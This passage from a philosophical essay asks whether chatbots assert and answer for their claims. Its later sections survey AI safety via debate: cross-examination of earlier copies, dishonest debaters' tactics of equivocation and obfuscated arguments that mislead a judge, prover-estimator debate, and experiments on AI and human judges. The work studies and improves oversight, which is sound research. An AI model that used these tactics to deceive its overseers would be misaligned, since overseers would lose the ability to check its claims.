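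They call the result a *testimony gap*. It corresponds to the better-known *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and nobody seems to be responsible. The same case can involve both gaps. A weapon that chooses whom to kill is alarming, but so is a program that only lists targets, if soldiers routinely attack them.

Sparrow and Flenady think the gap usually goes unnoticed because someone has already vouched for the machine. They borrow Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as he could from a photocell. If a human observer says it, the listener can also adopt the observer's claim and use it as a premise. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks until a person vouches for them. That person need not understand the machine. It may be enough that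 he has watched it work reliably and that his peers trust his judgement. The community can always revise its view of what he may vouch for, as later judges can overturn a precedent.

Someone who vouches for a machine's claim can still be challenged to justify it. If he replies "The machine said so", he has offered an excuse, not a justification. Sparrow and Flenady take this distinction from the philosopher John McDowell.

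The argument is weakest in its use of the word "responsible". In Brandom's theory, an asserter is responsible for justifying the claim. Sparrow and Flenady support the second premise by appealing to remorse and punishment. To connect these with justification, they point out that people feel shame at having missed an obvious detail, and that professions punish gross errors of judgement. These examples show that a careless claim can deserve blame, but not that the duty to give reasons for a claim consists in being open to blame.

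They also connect assertion with action. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab her favourite toy and flee, doesn't grasp what she has said. They note that ChatGPT could likewise report that red things are coloured but couldn't stop at a red light. It is reasonable to require speakers to act in line with their claims, but this has little to do with remorse. A chatbot that tells a user the museum is closed on Mondays can meet the requirement in a small way by taking the museum out of his Monday plan.

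The fourth step is too strong. If a chatbot produces a proof and a reader checks every line, the reader has a reason to believe the theorem even if nobody answers for the chatbot. Sparrow and Flenady could say that the reader accepts responsibility by checking. That saves the conclusion, but in such cases it then means little more than that somebody has to think the argument through. The conclusion has more force when a user can't check and has to take the chatbot's word.

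Philip Nickel compares machine speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She makes the request, but he is responsible for it. Williams and Bayne object that nobody is responsible in this way for an ordinary chatbot reply, because no human had a direct part in producing it. The company can vouch for the chatbot's general reliability, though it weakens even this assurance by warning that the chatbot makes mistakes.

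The question is easier to answer when someone passes the reply on. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who publish a model's text stake their reputation on it, and can't later treat the claim less seriously because a model wrote it. That seems right, but a user who only reads a reply publishes nothing. If he has checked fifty earlier answers about opening hours and found nearly all of them correct, he has evidence that the next one will be correct too. On Sparrow and Flenady's account, he is relying on his own observation, not on anyone's testimony.

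### A debt with no debtor

Löhr starts from his view that speakers answer to the particular people they told, whereas even strangers may demand to know who is responsible when a driverless car kills a pedestrian. In outline, he argues as follows:

1. An assertion creates a commitment that the speaker owes to particular hearers.
2. We can make sense of what chatbots output only by describing it as assertions, promises and other speech acts.
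3. So somebody must owe the user what these acts commit their speaker to.
4. The company and its engineers don't owe it, because they neither control nor foresee the particular replies.
5. The chatbot doesn't seem capable of owing anything.
6. So either chatbots don't speak, or we must widen our notion of responsibility to cover them.

The fourth step goes back to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias. He described an elevator that learns from the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this. Critics reply that such events are accidents, for which nobody need be responsible. Löhr thinks this reply doesn't work for speech, because it is hard to see how a statement could be an assertion if nobody owes the hearer anything for it.

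The second step relies heavily on vocabulary. Almotahari (2025) observes in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that we readily say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold and a printer "says" the ink is low. Nobody supposes that the printer has undertaken a commitment. Löhr could correctly answer that nobody argues with a printer about its reasons, but then the evidence lies in how users deal with chatbots, not in the words they use.

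The fourth and fifth steps both seem to conflate being blamed for a claim with answering for it. An engineer who couldn't have foreseen a false reply may deserve no blame for it, but his company can still owe the user a correction. A chatbot may likewise be unfit for blame and still be able to explain a claim or withdraw it. If so, we could avoid the dilemma with a modest change. We would hold a chatbot responsible for answering the user's challenges, but not in the sense that makes resentment appropriate.

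### Respect and the closed tab

Almotahari's own argument turns from what hearers may do to a speaker to what they owe it. A speaker has *discursive respect* for a hearer if he is disposed to take her goal in the conversation properly into account and to act accordingly. If she wants to know about Monday, he tries to get Monday right for her. The argument runs:

1. Only a speaker with discursive respect can be cooperative.
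2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that successful human assertions do.
5. That requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't assert.

Almotahari uses "assertion" narrowly, to mean a direct way of sharing knowledge in a joint inquiry. Most liars still assert, because they exploit the same ability to share knowledge while pretending to cooperate. Very young children don't assert in this sense, because adults manage a conversation with them instead of expecting them to do their share. Models may still convey knowledge, but more the way a clock or an animal's signal does.

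Almotahari's argument for the second premise is ingenious. In a joint project, a person who benefits from another's respect and gives none back is free-riding. Suppose someone asks a lost stranger whether he needs help but, as soon as the stranger starts to explain, says he was only curious and walks off. He has treated the stranger badly. If a chatbot had discursive respect for its user, or anything that played the same role, the user would owe it respect in return. But a user who closes the tab in the middle of a reply owes the chatbot no apology, so Almotahari concludes that it had no such respect for him. Some people do feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who dislike cruelty to animals in a video game, though they know no animal is involved.

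One can agree that closing the tab is harmless without accepting the conclusion. Insofar as a chatbot has a goal in the conversation, it is presumably that the user gets his answer, and a user who leaves after reading enough doesn't frustrate that goal. Walking away from a person is rude mainly because she may have more to say and may feel slighted. Almotahari himself comes close to making this point when he suggests that models aren't owed respect because disrespect can't make them "feel small".

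But a speaker who cannot feel small can still take care to get things right. If no discourtesy could hurt a doctor, her patients could walk out while she was talking without harming her, and her advice would be as careful and useful as before. Almotahari has to deny that a speaker could have this sort of care without putting hearers under an obligation, because he holds that the obligation is essential to discursive respect. A commitment theorist need not agree, since a speaker can owe something to a hearer who owes her nothing.

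Like Butlin and Viebahn, Almotahari ultimately relies on the claim that nothing can be bad for a language model. If researchers found that models can be harmed in the relevant ways, both objections would lose most of their force, even though the replies about the museum would be the same.

### What people do when machines mislead them

Commitment theories appeal to how people treat speakers, so it matters whether people actually blame machines. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) reports an experiment with 399 participants that compared judgements about robots and humans who lie. Participants judged separately whether the speaker lied, whether it intended to deceive, and how much blame it deserved.

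*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) reports that a series of studies suggested people blame robots in certain contexts, although philosophers consider this absurd. It investigates whether people blame robots because they attribute guilty states of mind to them. If so, their blame doesn't support the idea that a speaker without a mind can be bound by what it says. A practical worry is that people who blame the machine will excuse its owners and designers.

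A later experiment points the other way. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 people each read one of three stories, in which a robot said something false about the outside world, concealed an ability it had, or appeared to have one it lacked. Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, reports that participants accepted a lie that spared someone pain. They disapproved of the concealed ability most, and they usually blamed third parties, such as developers, for deceptions they found unacceptable.

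These findings don't necessarily conflict, since people may blame a robot when the story mentions nobody else but shift the blame when they suspect that someone designed the deception. But all of this work concerns robots that deceive, and a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours usually isn't deceiving anyone. A more useful experiment would describe an innocent false answer, vary whether the chatbot can explain and withdraw it, and ask separately who should answer the user's objection, who is to blame, and who should pay.

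### Answering without being to blame

People often have to answer for claims they can't be blamed for. The Sunday clerk at the tourist office, for example, had to answer for her colleague's mistake. A critic will say that she is not a counterexample, because people could blame her if she refused to explain. On this view, a duty to answer is empty unless someone can penalise the speaker for neglecting it.

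A penalty need not be painful. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom allows that a community can punish an offender by withdrawing a permission instead of beating him. A speaker who can't defend a claim loses his entitlement to it, however he feels about the loss. Hearers can likewise withdraw a chatbot's entitlement to the claim that a museum is open if it can't defend the claim when told that the doors are locked. People also stop trusting a slow clock, but a chatbot, unlike a clock, can regain their trust by giving a reason.

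Jülich's proposed certificates would work roughly this way, since a system that loses its support for a claim may no longer assert it, and nobody has to punish the system. The example has limits, because people would have to set the thresholds and audit the records, and they could be blamed for doing it badly.

On Marsili's definition, though, a speaker who answers challenges but isn't accountable, such as a competitive debater, falls short of asserting. Whether a chatbot is accountable depends on what accountability requires. If it only requires being open to criticism and having a reputation that can suffer, a chatbot may qualify, since a user can fairly complain that it had the right hours in its context window and gave the wrong ones, and he can warn his friends about it. But a chatbot without interests doesn't qualify if the speaker must suffer along with its reputation.

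MacFarlane's three duties divide in a similar way. Something that nobody can blame may still be able to justify a claim and withdraw it, but not to bear responsibility when someone has relied on it. If the user took a taxi to the locked museum, the chatbot can withdraw its answer, but it can't pay his fare, so he has to turn to the company for that. If Magnus and colleagues are right, the chatbot can't apologise either.

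## Holding AI debaters to their claims by cross-examination

A rule can bind someone without anyone blaming him for breaking it. A chess player who deliberately touches a piece has to move it, even if he sees that the move is bad. Researchers who want to supervise very capable AI systems have proposed a similar rule for claims, in a game that a model can lose because of what it said earlier.

### The debate game

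*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the game as a way to train systems that know more than their human trainers. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

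In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle one small point about passports instead of comparing every destination.

If Alice had instead answered Bob's "Bali" with "Wait, no… Hawaii!", she would have lost. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural, since people in a discussion learn from each other, but they are interested in fully trained debaters, who should have opened with their best answer. Still, the rule penalizes withdrawing a claim, which is often what a speaker ought to do.

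In a small experiment, two programs competed to convince a third, the judge, about which handwritten digit an image showed, by revealing a few of its pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels, but they couldn't lie about a pixel or later change what it meant, as they could if they argued in sentences.

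### A claim with several meanings

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested the game with people as debaters. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a question from a book of physics puzzles, and the other defended a wrong one. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the researchers imposed a structure. Each debater had to support the answer with a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the narrow point left at the end.

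Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity. Suppose one of them says that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He supports this with two claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and that there are two primes between 5 and 10. If his opponent attacks the claim about 0 to 5, he lists 2, 3 and 5. If she attacks the other, he lists 5 and 7. Both lists are right on some reading of "between", but no single reading saves the argument:

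| "Between" includes | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | The total counts 5 twice |
| Only the upper end | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The claim about 5 to 10 is false |
| Only the lower end | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The claim about 0 to 5 is false |
| Neither end | 2, 3 | 7 | Both claims are false |

If a debater uses a word as simple as "between", his opponent can just ask what he means by it. Clarifying a debater's meaning was much harder in the physics debates. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could include or leave out an air bubble in the ice, for example, and a debater had only 250 characters for an argument. The judge couldn't just rule against ambiguous statements either, because the honest debater's statements were bound to be ambiguous too.

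### Questioning an earlier copy

The remedy Barnes and colleagues proposed is a form of cross-examination:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the software keeps a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. The opponent may later put a short question to the copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since.
3. The opponent may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, each time without the copy knowing its other answers.
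4. The opponent uses the answers to decide what to attack, and can show any of them to the judge.

In the example, the opponent asks a copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy can't choose the convenient answer, because it doesn't know which claim she will attack. If it says no, only 7 is left and she attacks the claim about 5 to 10. If it says yes, she asks whether 0 to 5 also includes 5. If it does, the argument counts 5 twice, and if it doesn't, the claim about 0 to 5 is false. If the debater later gives a different meaning, she shows the judge the copy's answer. An evasive answer doesn't help much, since she can show that too when the debater tries to rely on the claim.

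Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this technique as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false.

Software can rerun a model from any earlier point in a debate, because it needs only the weights and the text up to that point. A court has no way to question a human witness as she was earlier. A lawyer can read a witness her statement from Tuesday, but by Thursday she has heard what the others said and knows which answer would hurt her. Police can question two suspects separately, but they are different people and may honestly remember things differently. Barnes and colleagues needed substitutes because their debaters were human. In one, the players agreed in good faith to go back and replay the debate from the disputed statement. In another, which they hadn't tested, each debater's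 partner would leave the room and later answer the question after reading only the earlier part.

### What the method assumes about the copy

It seems fair to count a copy's answer against the debater, because the copy has the same weights and the same text that the debater had when it made the claim. Yet copies can disagree by chance. Suppose a debater hasn't settled what it means, and its copies give one answer 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. Ten questions will then bring out both answers with probability

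1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

If the copies of an honest debater slip only 5 per cent of the time, ten answers will contain at least one slip about 40 per cent of the time. The rules let the opponent pick which answer to show, so the judge would need to see all ten to judge fairly.

The theoretical argument also assumes that each debater knows what the other knows, since both are copies of one model. The honest debater can then predict the opponent's answers and plan around them. In the LessWrong discussion of the write-up, a reader objected that two copies working separately on different puzzles wouldn't know what the other had found out. Another participant replied that the debaters could share internal activity as well as weights, as if one network were producing both sides' arguments, but conceded that such details were uncertain.

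Barnes and colleagues themselves also worried that training might never settle down. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with each other and the opponent can't predict what they'll say, but the opponent is a copy too. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to coordinate. They think such a game has no equilibrium for training to reach.

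If the assumptions hold, the theoretical gain from cross-examination is large. When the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge can make only quick checks, ordinary debate can settle the problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues said only that it seemed to help in practice, though.

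### A dishonest debater who never contradicts himself

Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* reported a tactic that cross-examination doesn't stop. The debater makes a long argument whose claims are all clear and nearly all true. Both sides know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it has smaller prime factors but doesn't reveal them. A dishonest debater says it has no such factors, because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. Both claims are unambiguous, and every copy of the debater will give the same answers. His opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but if she could reliably tell which half to attack at each split, she could factor the number. If an argument splits in two twenty times and contains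 a single mistake, an opponent who chooses at random will find it in about one in a million debates.

A sensible judge might see through this example, because factoring is well known to be hard and the test easy. Barnes and Christiano therefore put more weight on the physics puzzles, and they could build such arguments for all of them. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim supports his answer, then defends the claim in the same way, and so on. After enough steps, either he is defending something true or he has collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever he wants.

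Honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each had around 30 steps before it was half finished. A judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater at the end of a branch. In both kinds of debate, one side says the argument is sound, the other says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and the judge can't tell which to believe.

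Debaters often can't avoid the problem by writing out every step for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI can be far too long in a form that a person could check, so the debaters can explore only part of it.

### Giving odds instead of finding the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the prover, Alice, states an answer and splits her argument into subclaims. Her opponent, the estimator Bob, only gives probabilities, including how likely the subclaims are to be true together. He no longer has to say which subclaim is false. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim further, and Bob gives probabilities for the parts.

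Suppose Bob gave the subclaim a probability of 0.9, but his probabilities for its parts imply only 0.6. If Alice had said that 0.9 was too high, she gains 0.3 points on average (0.9 − 0.6), multiplied by a factor that grows each round. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's figures. So it is Bob who has to keep his probabilities consistent.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob can reject her conclusion by giving each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and adding that they can't all be true. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, so his figure is off by only 0.1. If she hides the mistake in the same way again, his next figure is off by at most 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by continuing.

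A dishonest Bob could try the same answer against a good argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice still wins if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is *stable*. Stability with a constant *ρ* means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the step they support goes wrong with a probability of at most

*ρ* · *ε*

Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies did, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be faulty before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that needs all of 100 subclaims to be true has a *ρ* of 100, and a one per cent doubt about each could be enough to defeat it. Alice's guaranteed winnings are at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument, so they shrink quickly as *ρ* grows. With three levels,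 that minimum is 1/256 for the drug example and one hundred-millionth for a *ρ* of 100.

So the method may reject a correct argument if every way of making it is unstable. But Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice even when her argument is unstable, and he doesn't need much more computing power than she has. The computing power he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so each step can have only a few. The theorem also shows only that Bob has a good strategy, not that training will find it. The July 2026 version repairs the proof, because an earlier preprint had defined stability wrongly.

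### What the experiments measured

The best-known experiment on cross-examining models, *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), took place outside a debate. One model, the examiner, spent up to five rounds questioning another, the examinee, about a claim the examinee had made, and then decided whether the claim was correct. The examiner and examinee could be the same model with different instructions. In one example, the examinee said that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

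The questions came from four datasets, 1,000 from each. On LAMA, a dataset of simple facts, asking ChatGPT whether it was sure exposed only 25.2 per cent of its false claims. When ChatGPT cross-examined itself three times and took the majority verdict, it rejected 75.8 per cent of the false claims, and 86.6 per cent of all the claims it rejected were false. Without follow-up questions, the share of its false claims that GPT-3 caught fell by between 6 and 7 percentage points.

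These models are long obsolete, but the way the method failed is still instructive. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations. In about 80 per cent of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one question falsely. They suggest that the model had learned falsehoods that were consistent with each other, so there was no contradiction to find. The effect on the examiner was the same as when a debater obfuscates, though the model wasn't hiding a mistake. The examinee also had access to its claim and its earlier answers, whereas Barnes and colleagues' copies have no access to anything that came later.

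More recent experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0. The result is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of questioning from that of hearing the other side.

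Much depends on the judge, because exposing two conflicting answers achieves little if the judge gives no weight to the conflict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 as one of its judges and gave it either well-grounded or erroneous initial beliefs. In one version of debate, its accuracy rose from 88.9 to 96.5 per cent when those beliefs were well-grounded but fell by 9.1 points when they were erroneous. Overall, debate left this judge no more accurate than consultancy did. Human judges have weaknesses too, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) suggests having them assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they pick a winner.

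Other designs specify what a challenge may target. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) includes a cross-examination stage in which debaters must state the type of each challenge. They can dispute evidence, question an assumption, or object that a definition is too broad. A challenge to "between" would count as an objection to a definition.

### A commitment or only an incentive

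Cross-examination penalizes inconsistency without anyone having to find out what a debater believes or whether it deserves blame. Arguably, a commitment needs nothing more. A debater's statement stays on the record, as in Hamblin's commitment stores, and answers from a copy of the debater fix what the statement means. The debater must then defend the statement against objections or concede them, and can't disown it when it becomes inconvenient.

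A debater's commitments are distinct from its rewards, because it can break the rules of debate without a penalty. Suppose a debater contradicts itself, the judge overlooks it, and the debater wins. If the model were just responding to rewards, as one might object, there would be nothing to criticise. But the judge has made a mistake, because Barnes and colleagues tell judges that a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that it misled them.

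A better objection is that a debater doesn't vouch for anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) instructs each model to argue for its assigned answer whether or not it thinks the answer is true. It also tells the model to look for an interpretation of the question that would make the answer right, which comes close to asking for the equivocation that cross-examination is meant to catch. The model thus resembles Marsili's competitive debater, who must give reasons but isn't accountable. Belief may still affect who wins, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect in its title, but the rules are the same whatever the model believes.

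Debate also handles retraction badly, because Alice loses the game if she withdraws her answer of Alaska, whereas a clerk who takes back a false claim has done what he should. Barnes and colleagues' rules are closer to ordinary conversation, because a debater may concede an objection to part of its argument and carry on. But training a model to win gives it no incentive to admit a mistake that nobody has noticed, and some incentive to make its mistakes hard to find.

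So there is a good case that a debater takes on a duty to answer for its claims, but only within the debate. The rules there bind it to its earlier claims, and the reward explains why it might comply, whether or not a training penalty counts as a sanction. Irving and colleagues point out that the debate doesn't have to be run after training, and that the system can simply give its opening answer. A user who is told that the museum is open on Mondays would then have no opponent to challenge the claim for him and no judge to appeal to. A chat product could still use cross-examination. If the user arrived to find only the café open, the software could go back to the point where the chatbot said "open" and ask a copy of the chatbot from that point whether that included the galleries.
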